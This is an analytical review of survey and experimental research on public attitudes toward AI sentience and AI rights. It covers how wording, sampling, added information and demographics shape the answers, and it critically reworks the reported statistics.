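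The small drop from 2023 to 2024 could easily be due to chance. Prolific users were more doubtful about today's AI but slightly more open to the possibility of sentient AI. Sixty-four percent of them had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the representative sample. Talking to a chatbot may make its limits more obvious, but the two samples also differed in many other ways.

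In the 2023 supplement, only 10 percent thought ChatGPT was sentient. So about half of the people who believe a sentient AI exists apparently have something else in mind, such as a humanoid robot or a system a company keeps secret.

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents to estimate the probability that an AI with subjective experience already existed, would exist by certain dates, or would never exist. The table shows the median answers.

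| An AI with subjective experience exists... | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Never | 25% | 10% |

Other respondents received a probability and had to name the year by which it would be reached. For the public, the median years were 2030 for a 10 percent chance, 2050 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent. These answers conflict with the first set, in which the chance was only 60 percent in 2100. Dreksler and colleagues consider the year forecasts less reliable because respondents could not answer "never". Someone who sees a one-in-four chance that no AI will ever have experiences can't consistently name a year by which the chance of an AI having them reaches 90 percent.

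In the AIMS surveys, the public expects sentient AI much earlier, within about five years. Respondents guess a single number of years, and some may give the time at which sentient AI starts to seem plausible. That would be close to the 2030 date that Dreksler and colleagues found for a 10 percent chance.

Most people would give an AI some moral consideration without being certain that it has experiences, but they would need to think it more likely than not. The public's median threshold was 67 percent confidence. The typical respondent put the chance of AI having experiences at 5 percent for 2024 and 60 percent for 2100, both below that threshold.

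The public's estimates could rise quickly, however, because a majority thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. As AI systems do more of this work, these people will have to either credit them with subjective experience or give up that assumption. There was no task in the survey that a majority of the AI researchers thought required subjective experience.

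### Enthusiasts, skeptics and the people in between

The three clusters of respondents in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* differ in their beliefs about robot minds as well as in their support for rights. The 99 people in the most favorable cluster, the enthusiasts, tended to believe that future robots would both think and feel. The 245 people in the middle cluster believed that robots would have some capacity for thought but doubted that they would feel. The 93 skeptics saw robots mainly as machines.

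Respondents had to suppose that each reason for granting rights applied, for example that robots can experience pain, before judging it. The reasons fell into two groups, one about compassion (such as pain and feelings) and one about cognition (such as language and superintelligence). The table shows each cluster's average ratings, with those for reasons and rights on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Enthusiasts | Middle | Skeptics |
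|---|---|---|---|
| Robots will be able to think | 5.12 | 3.93 | 3.10 |
| Robots will be able to feel | 3.97 | 2.53 | 1.65 |
| Robots will be able to interact with the world | 6.35 | 5.75 | 5.23 |
| Compassion reasons are convincing | 5.96 | 4.90 | 2.47 |
| Cognition reasons are convincing | 5.15 | 3.84 | 1.94 |
| Support for technical rights | 6.21 | 5.19 | 3.32 |
| Support for social and political rights | 5.31 | 3.34 | 1.84 |

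The researchers formed the clusters from the answers about rights and reasons, so the enthusiasts naturally support more rights than the skeptics. The top three rows are more informative because they show beliefs about robots' capacities, which the researchers did not use to form the clusters. The clusters still fall in the same order on these beliefs.

The cluster descriptions are only relative, though. The enthusiasts' average for feeling (3.97) is almost the same as the middle cluster's average for thinking (3.93), so the enthusiasts can be said to believe that robots will feel only in comparison with the other two clusters.

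The boundaries between the clusters are also somewhat arbitrary. The same research team had found four clusters when it analyzed the Americans alone. In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) grouped 283 American Prolific users by their concern for AI and their emotions toward it. They settled on three clusters, although one statistical test favored two and another favored eight. The clusters ranged from low to high concern. People probably differ by degree rather than falling into three distinct types.

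*Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* concludes that a broad consensus on robot rights first requires agreement about whether robots will ever think and feel. Such agreement would probably not persuade the skeptics. Even when they were supposed to imagine robots with feelings or pain, they found reasons based on compassion unconvincing, rating them 2.47 on average. Some may have refused to imagine it, and the researchers acknowledge that respondents could have interpreted these questions in different ways. Others may think that a machine shouldn't have rights whatever it feels.

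Americans were more likely than others to be enthusiasts, and people in the Asian sample were more likely to be in the middle. Europeans leaned toward skepticism, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People aged 55 and over were more often skeptics. There was weaker evidence that enthusiasts had less education and met robots more often. Gender, knowledge of robots and working in computing or engineering made no clear difference.

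These relationships are weak. Cramér's V, which measures how closely two groupings are related on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.17 for region and 0.11 for age, based on the published test results. The enthusiast cluster had only 99 members from all three regions, so at least half of the 200 Americans must have been outside it.

Age can't explain why Americans were more enthusiastic, because the American sample had more people over 50 than the others and older people tended to be skeptics. Culture might explain it, but the researchers call this conclusion premature. They cite Bartneck and colleagues (2007), who also found Americans the most positive about robots, followed by Japanese people and then Europeans. But they also cite MacDorman and colleagues (2008), who found no strong differences between Americans and Japanese people. The regional samples were small, and the Americans answered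 a year before the others.

### What predicts support within each cluster

The researchers also looked for beliefs that predicted support for rights among people in the same cluster. The table shows the strongest predictor for each kind of right. The first number is how much support rises, in standard deviations, when the belief rises by one standard deviation. The percentage is the share of the variation in support that the belief explains together with any other predictors the researchers kept.

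| Cluster | Social and political rights | Technical rights |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | Robots will think: 0.42 (23%) | Robots will interact: 0.37 (14%) |
| Middle | Robots will feel: 0.44 (19%) | Robots will interact: 0.28 (17%) |
| Skeptics | Robots will think: 0.54 (41%) | Robots will think: 0.30 (25%) |

The middle cluster matters most for public opinion because it contains over half of the respondents. Its members doubted that robots would feel, but those who doubted it less were more willing to let robots vote, own property or earn wages. Within the cluster, a belief score one standard deviation (1.22 points) higher went with about 0.41 points more support. An increase of that size would raise the cluster's average support from 3.34 to 3.75, still below the midpoint of 4, so even a fairly large change in belief might leave these people slightly opposed on average.

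Enthusiasts may also care about whether robots feel, and the middle cluster may also care about whether they think. The study used stepwise regression, which keeps the smallest set of predictors that explains the answers well. People who expect robots to think also tend to expect them to feel, and when two beliefs overlap like this, the method may keep whichever fits slightly better and drop the other. With fewer than 100 people in a cluster, a few unusual answers can decide which one it keeps.

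Overlap between measures can also produce strange results. Among the skeptics, support for social and political rights rose with the belief that robots will think, but fell with the belief that they will have uniquely human traits, which include intelligence. People are unlikely to favor these rights for robots that think but oppose them for robots that are intelligent. The two measures probably capture much the same belief, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

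### Age, politics and experience with AI

Younger people and liberals are generally more favorable to AI rights. Lima and colleagues found this in 2020 for people under 35 and liberals. Pauketat and Anthis asked participants about six of that study's policies, on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared the answers by generation.

| Generation | People | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Generation Z (18–25) | 81 | 2.68 |
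| Millennials (26–41) | 131 | 2.63 |
| Generation X (42–57) | 49 | 2.20 |
| Baby boomers (58–76) | 22 | 1.81 |

The difference between the youngest and oldest generations is large, with a Hedges' g of about 0.97, but there were only 22 baby boomers and the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Generation Z in this sample was less opposed to these policies than older people were, but still didn't favor them on average, scoring below the midpoint of 3. The survey can't show whether today's young people will keep their views as they age.

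In this study, demographic characteristics and contact with AI together accounted for 13 percent of the differences in people's moral exclusion of AI, or 8 percent after adjusting for the number of characteristics. Moral exclusion is the refusal to apply moral standards such as fairness to AI. Adding personality, beliefs and emotions brought the total to 70 percent.

That 70 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the strongest predictors overlaps with the attitude it predicts. This predictor was "substratism", the researchers' term for prejudice against AI because of what it is made of, measured with statements such as "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans." Someone who agrees with this has more or less already said that they exclude AI from moral concern. Being a science fiction fan is a more interesting predictor, since a person can love films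 about robots without wanting to give them rights. Fans were clearly less likely to exclude AI (a standardized effect of -0.36, compared with 0.48 for substratism).

In the 2021 AIMS survey, a vegan diet and exposure to stories and other material about AI were among the best predictors of moral concern for AI. Age and gender were also fairly consistent predictors, while politics, religion, education and income predicted only some of the attitudes. The result for vegans should be read with caution because only 0.5 percent of the representative sample in 2024 was vegan. If the share was similar in 2021, the result depends on about six of the 1,232 respondents.

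Pauketat and colleagues' 2024 data imply that very liberal respondents scored about 0.65 points higher than very conservative ones on an index of how well people think we should treat sentient AI, which averaged 3.98 in the representative sample. This rough estimate is based on their calculation of how far demographic differences could explain the gap between their representative and Prolific samples. But politics had almost no relationship with how much moral concern people expressed for different kinds of AI. Liberals may be more willing to agree with statements about protection in general without caring more about AI in particular.

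Within the 2024 samples, people who read or watched more about AI expressed more concern for it. Yet the Prolific users, who had more exposure to such material and more contact with AI, were less concerned than the representative sample (2.51 compared with 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5). People who find AI fascinating may seek out stories about it, which would explain the first result even if the stories don't change anyone's mind. The second result could come from some other difference between people who take paid surveys and the general public. These findings therefore don't show that the public will want more rights for AI as more people use it.

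### Do beliefs about minds lead to support for rights?

Suppose a woman thinks that her father's care robot has feelings and should have legal rights. She may want it to have rights because she believes it can suffer. Or she may have grown fond of it first and then come to see feelings in its behavior. Or she may simply love technology, and so expect great things of robots and favor any proposal that sounds good for them.

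How opinion might change depends on which of these is most common. If believing that AIs have minds leads people to support AI rights, they would respond to scientific evidence about AI minds. If sympathy leads to the belief, a company could increase support for AI rights by giving its robots big eyes and gentle voices.

Sympathy may help explain people's moral attitudes toward AI. Pauketat and Anthis cite research linking meat eating to denying that animals have feelings, which suggests that how people want to treat animals can shape their beliefs about animals' minds. In their own study, positive emotions toward AI, such as respect and compassion, predicted less moral exclusion even after accounting for all the other predictors. Negative emotions such as fear and disgust made no clear difference.

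There is less evidence that a general liking for technology explains willingness to grant rights. Participants who said they got on well with technology and machines were hardly less likely than others to exclude AI from moral concern (a standardized effect of -0.04). This may understate the effect of liking technology, because the researchers had already controlled for science fiction fandom and other attitudes that may go along with it. But *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* also found no clear difference between computing professionals and other people.

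People who believe more strongly that AIs have minds also tend to be more supportive of AI rights. Pauketat and Anthis found a correlation of 0.43 for belief in the minds of current AI and 0.60 for future AI. Any of the three explanations would account for such a correlation, so a stronger one doesn't help to choose between them.

Experiments can test cause and effect better, because researchers randomly assign what each participant is told. They could show everyone the same video of a care robot, then tell half of the participants that it can feel pain and the other half that it can't. If the first half supported more rights, belief would be at least part of the cause. To test the opposite direction, researchers could say nothing about the robot's mind and tell half of the participants a touching story about its years caring for an old man. If these people were then more likely to think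 that the robot has feelings, sympathy would have shaped their beliefs. Both experiments could find an effect, since belief and sympathy may reinforce each other.

Existing experiments show how hard it is to change only one thing at a time. Pauketat and Anthis describe a 2018 study by Wang and Krumhuber in which people thought robots built for companionship had more emotional capacity than robots built for profit. They were also more inclined to protect highly valued companion robots from electric shocks. This may be because they believed these robots could feel, but a companion is also easier to like than a machine that makes money for a company.

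Describing a robot as more capable can also make it more threatening. Pauketat and Anthis cite experiments in which people felt more threatened by robots that were more autonomous or that outperformed humans at physical and mental tasks. This may be another reason why describing AI systems as fully autonomous barely raised support for rights in the study by Lima and colleagues. Some participants may have found the autonomous systems more deserving while others found them more dangerous, so that the two reactions largely canceled out.

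Conjoint experiments can more cleanly separate the effects of features such as whether an AI feels pain, looks human, speaks fluently or cooperates with people. Participants compare descriptions of AI systems in which these features vary randomly and independently, so researchers can estimate how much the ability to feel pain increases support for protecting an AI when the systems are otherwise equally human-looking and cooperative. Participants may still assume details they weren't given, such as that an AI that feels pain also holds grudges. They may also consistently prefer to protect an AI that feels pain over one that doesn't, but oppose legal rights for both, so researchers would have to ask about each right separately.

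An experiment of this kind measures people's reactions to a short description, but they form their real opinions over years. Researchers could follow the same people over time to see whether belief in AI feelings tends to come before or after support for rights. The AIMS surveys can't show this because each one uses a separate sample. The share of Americans who believe sentient AI already exists stayed just under a fifth between 2023 and 2024, but it could have stayed there even if many people had changed their minds in opposite directions.

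## How wording and added information change the answers

In 2023, 37.7 percent of US adults with an opinion supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 26.8 percent supported them for AI systems in general. The two statements differed only by the word "sentient", but that word changes the proposal. Someone who wants rights only for machines that can suffer should answer the two differently.

Other wording changes don't alter the proposal. If more people agreed that "robots should get wages" than that "robots should earn wages", the difference would come from style, and many respondents probably wouldn't have a settled opinion. Experiments on AI rights have often changed the style and the proposal at once, so a big difference between two phrasings doesn't necessarily mean that people lack settled opinions.

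### The word "sentient"

The Sentience Institute used several statements in both of its 2023 surveys. They were about sentient AI in the main survey, but Pauketat and colleagues dropped the word "sentient" for the supplement.

| Statement | All AI (supplement) | Sentient AI (main survey) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-programming it without its consent is wrong | 29.7% | 45.2% | 15.5 |
| Torturing it is wrong | About 61% | About 76% | About 15 |
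| Welfare standards should protect its well-being | 42.9% | 57.5% | 14.6 |
| It should have legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% | 10.9 |
| I support campaigns against its exploitation | 53.0% | 55.8% | 2.8 |

The gap on legal rights is 10.9 percentage points, with 26.8 percent agreeing in the supplement and 37.7 percent in the main survey. Allowing for chance in who answered, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is 7.1 to 14.7 points. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.268 × 0.732 / 1,099 + 0.377 × 0.623 / 1,169) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points, where 1,099 and 1,169 are the numbers of respondents to the supplement and the main survey.

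The published interval is slightly wider, from 6.7 to 14.9, probably because the percentages leave out people with no opinion, while the calculation counts everyone. If about 13 percent of each sample had no opinion on legal rights, the margin would grow from 3.8 to 4.1 points, which matches the published figure. Weighting the answers to match the US population also widens the interval, but hardly at all here. In the supplement, it reduced the effective sample size only from 1,099 to 1,082.

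Chance can't explain the gap on legal rights. The gap on exploitation is only 2.8 points, and the same calculation gives a margin of 4.1 points, so that gap could be due to chance.

The word "sentient" made surprisingly little difference to support for the campaigns. "Torture" suggests a victim just as "exploitation" does, yet the gap there was about 15 points. Perhaps some people thought of criminals exploiting AI, such as scammers who use a chatbot to write fake letters from a bank. They would support a campaign against that whether or not the chatbot had feelings. This reading would have come easily to respondents in the supplement, who had already answered many questions about the dangers of AI.

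Those earlier questions complicate every comparison in the table. The supplement emphasized risk and safety, while the main survey emphasized morality, and Pauketat and colleagues wanted to compare the two approaches. The supplement also ran slightly later. Respondents were not randomly assigned to one version or the other, so the gaps could come from the word, the surrounding questions or the date. The margins of error don't account for any of these differences.

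Both surveys used the same wording to ask about a ban on developing sentient AI, but support was eight points higher in the supplement. If questions about risk caused that difference, they could plausibly have lowered support for legal rights by several points.

Still, sentience probably explains a good part of the gap. In the supplement, support for a "bill of rights" for sentient AI was 12.6 points higher than support for legal rights for all AI. The same people rated both proposals, after the same questions about risk. The proposals differed in other ways too, but a bill of rights sounds, if anything, more ambitious than legal rights.

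The table could understate the effect of sentience. Respondents to the supplement read a definition of "robots/AIs" that included "virtual copies of human brains" and systems that may exist only in the future. Some of the 26.8 percent may have been thinking of a copied brain and assumed it could feel.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 participants in total. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Reading about a sentient AI increased moral consideration more than reading about an autonomous one. The researchers measured moral consideration for AI in general, so the effect extended beyond the AI that participants had read about.

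Neither description consistently affected which policies participants preferred. These policies were about regulating AI, so the experiments don't directly test the legal-rights gap. They suggest that it is easier to make people care about AI than to change what they want the government to do.

Participants who read about a sentient AI also tended to see it as more autonomous. AIMS respondents who read "sentient" may similarly imagine a machine with plans of its own, so some of the gaps in the table may reflect perceived autonomy as well as the capacity to suffer.

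In an online experiment, 1,163 participants read descriptions of AIs that varied on 11 features and judged how wrong it would be to harm them. All 11 features made harm seem worse, and a human-like body had one of the largest effects, along with social qualities such as expressing emotions and cooperating. A survey statement about "sentient robots/AIs" doesn't specify the AI's body or social behavior, so two people who give different answers may have pictured different machines.

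### Three phrasings of each right

Lima and colleagues randomly assigned their three phrasings: indirect (the AI is the object), direct (the AI is the subject) and explicit (with the word "right"). About 420 people rated each version of each right.

The table shows the phrasing that stood out for each right, with the effect in Hedges' g. Where a phrasing differed from both others, the researchers report the smaller of the two differences, so most of the effects are minimums.

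| Right | Phrasing that stood out | Effect on support |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Indirect: "Valid contracts can have robots as parties" | At least 0.46 higher |
| Occupation | Indirect: "No one can coerce AI programs to complete any work" | At least 0.36 higher |
| Suing and being sued | Indirect: "Someone should be able to sue and be sued by robots" | 0.20 higher than explicit |
| Assets | Indirect: "assets can be possessed by robots" | At least 0.16 higher |
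| Life | Indirect: "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots" | At least 0.21 lower |
| Copyright | Explicit: "Robots should have the rights granted under copyright law" | At least 0.18 higher |
| Pay | Explicit: "Robots should have the right to receive payment for their work" | At least 0.08 higher |
| Nationality | Explicit: "Robots should have the right to a nationality" | At least 0.07 lower |
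| Privacy | Explicit: "Robots should have the right to privacy" | At least 0.18 lower |
| Free speech | Explicit: "Robot should have the right to freedom of speech" | At least 0.18 lower |
| Cruelty | Explicit: "Robots should have the right against cruel punishment or treatment" | At least 0.39 lower |

The phrasing changed answers about contracts by about 0.6 points on the scale from -2 to +2, which is a big effect for a change of wording. Since the three versions together averaged -0.86, the indirect version must have averaged roughly -0.5 or higher and the other two roughly -1.1 or lower. The effects for pay and nationality are less certain. With 420 people per version, a difference below about 0.14 could easily be chance, so on those questions the explicit phrasing may not really have differed from both of the others.

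Lima and colleagues suggest that the indirect phrasing often won more support because it sounds like a new duty for people instead of a new right for a machine. Their own examples don't fit this explanation well. The statement with the largest effect, "Valid contracts can have robots as parties," gives nobody a duty. Support fell for "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots," even though that statement clearly gives everyone a duty.

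Another explanation, which fits the examples better, is that "can" makes a sentence sound like a description of how things are. Someone who believes software already makes valid purchases might agree that contracts "can" have robots as parties without wanting to change any law. The indirect statements on contracts, occupation and assets all use "can", and all three were more popular than the other versions. Those on lawsuits and life use "should be able to", and their results were mixed. Five examples are too few to prove this explanation, but they suggest that the indirect phrasing often changed the question from what the law should be to what is possible.

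The right to life changed differently. Its indirect version was less popular, which isn't surprising because it would forbid any shutdown.

Acquiescence, the general tendency to agree with statements, can't explain these differences, because respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement in every version.

### What the word "right" does

Calling something a right lowered support for protection from cruelty, privacy and free speech. Protection from cruelty had the study's only positive average, +0.17 across three wordings. The wording that called it a right scored at least half a point below each of the other two (a g of 0.39 is about half a point on this scale). It must therefore have averaged about -0.2 or lower, and the other two about +0.35 or higher. This estimate suggests that people approved of the protection, on average, only when it wasn't called a right.

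Clumsy wording may explain part of this effect, since people rarely speak of a "right against" something and an awkward sentence can make a proposal seem odd. But support also fell for privacy and free speech, whose explicit versions sound natural.

The explicit phrasing helped with copyright. "Copyright" already contains the word "right", so mentioning rights adds little that could put people off. The statement also refers to an existing law, which may have made the proposal seem more ordinary than a new right would.

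The question about pay comes closest to testing the word "right" alone. The direct version was "Robots should receive payment for their work", and the explicit one added little more than "have the right to". Support rose slightly, if at all, with the explicit wording. The two versions still differ in meaning, because a right can go unused. A woman who helps out in her sister's shop may have a right to wages and never ask for them. The direct version requires every robot to be paid, so the explicit version is arguably the milder demand.

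This is consistent with the low support for legal rights in the AIMS surveys. It suggests that the word "right" puts people off most when they would accept the same protection without it, such as protection from cruelty, and makes less difference when the proposal is already about money and law.

The phrasing mattered less the second time participants rated the rights. The effect of the indirect phrasing fell from at least 0.46 to at least 0.16 for contracts, and from at least 0.36 to at least 0.11 for occupation. For cruelty, the effect of the explicit phrasing fell from at least 0.39 to at least 0.18. Between the two ratings, participants had read the cards about who can hold legal rights, which may have given them a clearer idea of the proposals. They may also have tried to be consistent. The researchers drew the phrasing again at random for the second round, so about two-thirds of participants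 saw each right in a new version, and some may have repeated their first answer to avoid contradicting themselves.

### Robots, AI programs and full autonomy

Average support did not clearly differ between participants who read about "robots" and those who read about "AI programs", either before or after they read the cards. The exception was lawsuits, where participants slightly favored AI programs, but this preference shrank from a g of 0.18 to 0.12 after they read the cards.

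This makes it easier to compare questionnaires that use different words, such as the RRR scale, which covers only robots. However, the result dates from 2020, when many people had no particular product in mind for "AI program". Today they are likely to think of a chatbot they use at work, while they may still associate "robot" with a machine from a film.

The description "fully autonomous" had a small effect, which grew from a g of 0.10 before the cards to 0.17 afterward. In the second round, it raised support for the rights to sue and be sued, life, copyright and free speech by 0.13 to 0.16. The cards may have made autonomy seem more relevant. A participant who has just learned that a company is legally separate from its owners might think a machine needs some independence before the law can treat it the same way.

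Experiments by Pauketat, Shank and colleagues support the idea that sympathy and fear partly offset each other here. Describing an AI as autonomous increased moral consideration, but it also made AI seem more threatening, and increased this sense of threat more than describing the AI as sentient did.

### Learning who can hold rights

The cards in the study by Lima and colleagues came in four sets. Each participant read one set, chosen at random, for an average of 97.5 seconds. The table shows how much average support for all 11 rights rose afterward.

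| Subject of the cards | Participants | Increase in support (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-human holders of rights, such as the Whanganui River | 306 | 0.44 |
| Legal personhood as a concept that isn't limited to humans | 296 | 0.28 |
| Scholars' disagreement about what legal personhood requires | 286 | 0.14 |
| Past and present limits on the rights of women, slaves and children | 382 | 0.13 |

The most effective cards raised support by 0.41 points on the scale from -2 to +2. Their effects were largest for suing and being sued (+0.60), contracts (+0.58) and assets (+0.55). Lima and colleagues point out that these cards mentioned companies' rights to sue and to make contracts, so participants had read a precedent for both just before rating them. People may have opposed these rights partly because they believed only humans could have them.

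The cards on limits to human rights had much less effect. The researchers think that participants saw no connection between machines and people who had been denied rights. Some may instead have seen the connection and taken offense at a comparison between slaves and software.

For contracts, rewording the statement had about as much effect as the most effective cards (g of at least 0.46, compared with 0.44). Changing a verb in the question may shift answers as much as giving people information does.

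None of the four sets turned average opposition to a right into support. Averaged over all four sets, the scores for nine of the ten rights that people opposed moved 27 to 37 percent of the way to the neutral midpoint. The score for assets, for example, rose by 0.32 from -0.98, which is 33 percent of the distance, and the score for copyright rose by 0.14 from -0.39, which is 35 percent. The score for free speech, the tenth right, moved 54 percent of the way.

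Opposition seems to have softened by about a third for almost every right after participants saw the cards. Rights that were already close to neutral did not rise above it, though we might expect them to if the cards had won people over. Many participants may have become less sure that AI rights were absurd without coming to want them. Careless answers in the second round could produce a similar pattern, because random clicking pulls every average toward the middle, but it should also have pulled support for protection from cruelty down toward zero. That support rose slightly, if it changed at all.

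### Other reasons why support could have risen

Lima and colleagues acknowledge that most of the cards were somewhat one-sided, and they recommend testing opposing arguments in future work. No card was about a company using its AI system to avoid paying a victim, for example, or about a court that can't punish a machine. In a real political debate, people would hear these arguments alongside the one about the river.

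The study also had no group that rated the rights twice without reading about legal personhood in between, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the cards and how much from answering similar questions twice within minutes. Participants who noticed the repetition may have guessed that the researchers hoped to see a change.

Lima and colleagues think this was a minor problem because participants spent a reasonable time reading and the changes were consistently positive. The second reason isn't convincing, because people who wanted to please the researchers would also have moved consistently in the direction the cards suggested. The flat result for cruelty is better evidence, since someone who wanted to seem more favorable to AI rights would presumably have raised that rating too.

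All four groups answered twice, so repetition alone should have affected them about equally. Even if repetition caused the whole 0.13-point increase among people who read about limits on human rights, support rose by 0.28 points more among those who read the cards on non-human holders of rights. That difference is a more cautious estimate of the cards' effect than 0.41, although more obviously persuasive cards could also create more pressure to agree.

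The group sizes raise another doubt. A difference as large as 382 to 286 would almost never happen by chance if everyone were equally likely to get each set. The exclusions probably removed more people from some groups than from others. For example, after the cards on scholarly disagreement, participants had to say whether a consensus existed, and the researchers discarded anyone who failed this kind of check more than once. If some checks were harder than others, the people left in the four groups may have differed in how carefully they read.

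Lima and colleagues also report that, of the participants who had opposed AI rights overall, 16.6 percent favored them after seeing the cards. A small change in answers could be enough to make this switch. Each participant's score was the average of 11 answers. Someone whose answers added up to -1 counted as opposed, but if two of those answers rose by one step each, the total became +1 and the person counted as favorable.

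Some people would have moved from opposed to favorable even without seeing any cards. A mildly favorable participant who happened to get the harsher phrasings in the first round could have scored below zero, and would probably have gotten gentler ones in the second. This is called regression to the mean. People selected for a low score tend to score higher the next time because bad luck contributed to the low score. To judge how much this matters, we would need to know how many people moved from favorable to opposed, and Lima and colleagues don't report that number.

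Participants with a more positive attitude toward AI and robots changed their views more after reading the cards. Lima and colleagues interpret this as an effect of attitudes that people already held. But participants answered the questions about general attitudes at the end of the survey, so the cards could have improved their opinion of AI in general as well as their opinion of its rights.

The smaller Qualtrics sample can't settle these doubts. With 164 people and four sets of cards, only about 41 would have read each set. The two samples ranked the 11 rights similarly before the cards (a correlation of 0.86) and somewhat less similarly afterward (0.66).

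### The same proposal with a different introduction

In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues tested two introductions to the same question, which asked whether people would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". One introduction described an open letter from more than 1,000 technology leaders who feared "profound risks to society and humanity". The other described the letter's critics, who argued that AI research could bring enormous social and economic benefits.

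Support was 69.1 percent after people read about the fears and 65.9 percent after they read about the benefits. Unlike most AIMS percentages, these include people who weren't sure. The 3.2-point difference is small. If half the sample read each version, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If everyone read both versions, the margin would be narrower, but people might have repeated their first answer to avoid seeming inconsistent.

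About two-thirds supported the pause even when they had just read an argument against it. But the argument was only one sentence long, and respondents had already answered many questions about AI risk. The version of the question with this argument also mentioned the letter calling for a pause, which reminded people that the idea had supporters.

A newer experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested style more thoroughly. It analyzed answers from 815 Americans recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026. Most participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. The researchers had edited the texts into two versions with the same content, one that described the systems in human terms and one that didn't. For example, where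 one version states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the other refers to "the mechanisms behind them".

Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers compared the changes in the two groups. Lima and colleagues' study would have benefited from this kind of comparison, because answering twice should affect both groups equally. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 outcomes favored the conclusion that human-like language made little or no difference, and the other was inconclusive. The outcomes included views on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI and whether it will replace workers.

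Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterward they saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. For the effect on society, the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinion had changed than if it hadn't. The result for safety testing is weaker, partly because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading, always in the same order. The articles didn't clearly change views on whether humans could lose control of AI.

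Both results fit Hou and colleagues' interpretation that changing the substance of a text matters more than changing its style. They are compatible with the large phrasing effects in the 2020 study because Lima and colleagues changed the statements that people rated, and often what those statements proposed, while Hou and colleagues changed only what people read beforehand.

None of the questions in the 2026 experiment concerned rights for AI, and style could matter more on that topic. Most people have some experience of whether AI is good or bad for society, but few have had to decide whether a robot should own anything, so they have less to rely on besides the survey's wording. The 2020 experiment still seems to be the only one that randomly varied the phrasing of each right.

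## What the samples and scales can and cannot measure

Small changes to the wording of a statement about AI rights can change the average answer substantially. The results also depend on who answers, whether they have an opinion, and how much a rating from 1 to 7 can express. The surveys are therefore better for ranking rights by popularity than for estimating how many people support any one of them.

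### Who answers

Lima and colleagues concluded that the views of Mechanical Turk users resemble those of the general population. Their main evidence is a rank correlation of 0.855 between these users and the 164 Qualtrics respondents, measured before respondents saw the cards. With 11 rights to rank, a correlation of this size would result if, for example, eight rights each stood two places higher or lower in one sample than in the other and the remaining three kept their places.

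A rank correlation does not measure the level of support. If every right had scored exactly one point higher among the Qualtrics respondents than in the other sample, the correlation would have been a perfect 1 because the order would have been the same, yet all 11 rights would have had positive averages. Lima and colleagues chose not to compare exact levels because the layouts differed.

The overlap between the two sets of answers is more informative about levels, and it ranged from 0.749 for assets to 0.881 for cruelty. Two random samples from one population would have had an overlap of roughly 0.94. The two groups' answers therefore differed by more than chance would explain, although differences in layout, as well as in the people, could be responsible.

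The fall in the correlation to 0.664 after the cards may be due to chance. The averages of the seven least popular rights lay within 0.24 points of each other before the cards and within 0.16 afterward. In a sample of 164, chance can easily move an average by 0.1, which is enough to change the order of rights this close together.

Percentages from small samples are uncertain too. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the usual formula for the margin of error. When opinion is evenly split, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of people. The table applies this formula to some of the groups in this research.

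| Group | People | Margin of error, if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
| Lima and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | 1,270 | 2.7 points |
| AIMS national sample, 2024 | 1,099 | 3.0 points |
| *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, United States | 200 | 6.9 points |
| Lima and colleagues, Qualtrics | 164 | 7.7 points |
| *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, Asia | 142 | 8.2 points |
| *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, Europe | 97 | 10.0 points |

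The margin of error for a difference between two groups is larger than for either group alone. For the 97 Europeans and 200 Americans, it is about 12 points, so chance could easily produce a ten-point gap between them.

The Mechanical Turk sample has the smallest margin of error in the table, although only 3 percent of its members were in the oldest age group. The margin covers only random sampling error and assumes that everyone in the population had the same chance of taking part. Recruiting another thousand Mechanical Turk users would shrink the margin but would not make the sample more representative of the country.

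Few studies of opinion on AI meet that assumption. Among 112 studies in the database behind the review, 18 percent used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Another 39 percent used online samples with quotas or weights to make them more representative, and 43 percent used neither.

The Sentience Institute recruits people for AIMS from several commercial online panels, sets quotas for characteristics such as age, income and education, and then weights the answers so that the sample matches the census. People who join panels therefore stand in for demographically similar people who would never join one. This works well only if the two groups think alike about AI.

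### A gap that demographics don't explain

In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues compared a national sample with Prolific users recruited through the platform's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The two samples still differed significantly on 82 percent of the items.

Prolific users scored 0.43 points lower than the national sample on a 1-to-5 scale of moral concern for AI (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.51), after the researchers weighted both samples to match the census. The published test result implies a Hedges' g of about 0.45, so a random member of the national sample would express more concern than a random Prolific user about 62 percent of the time.

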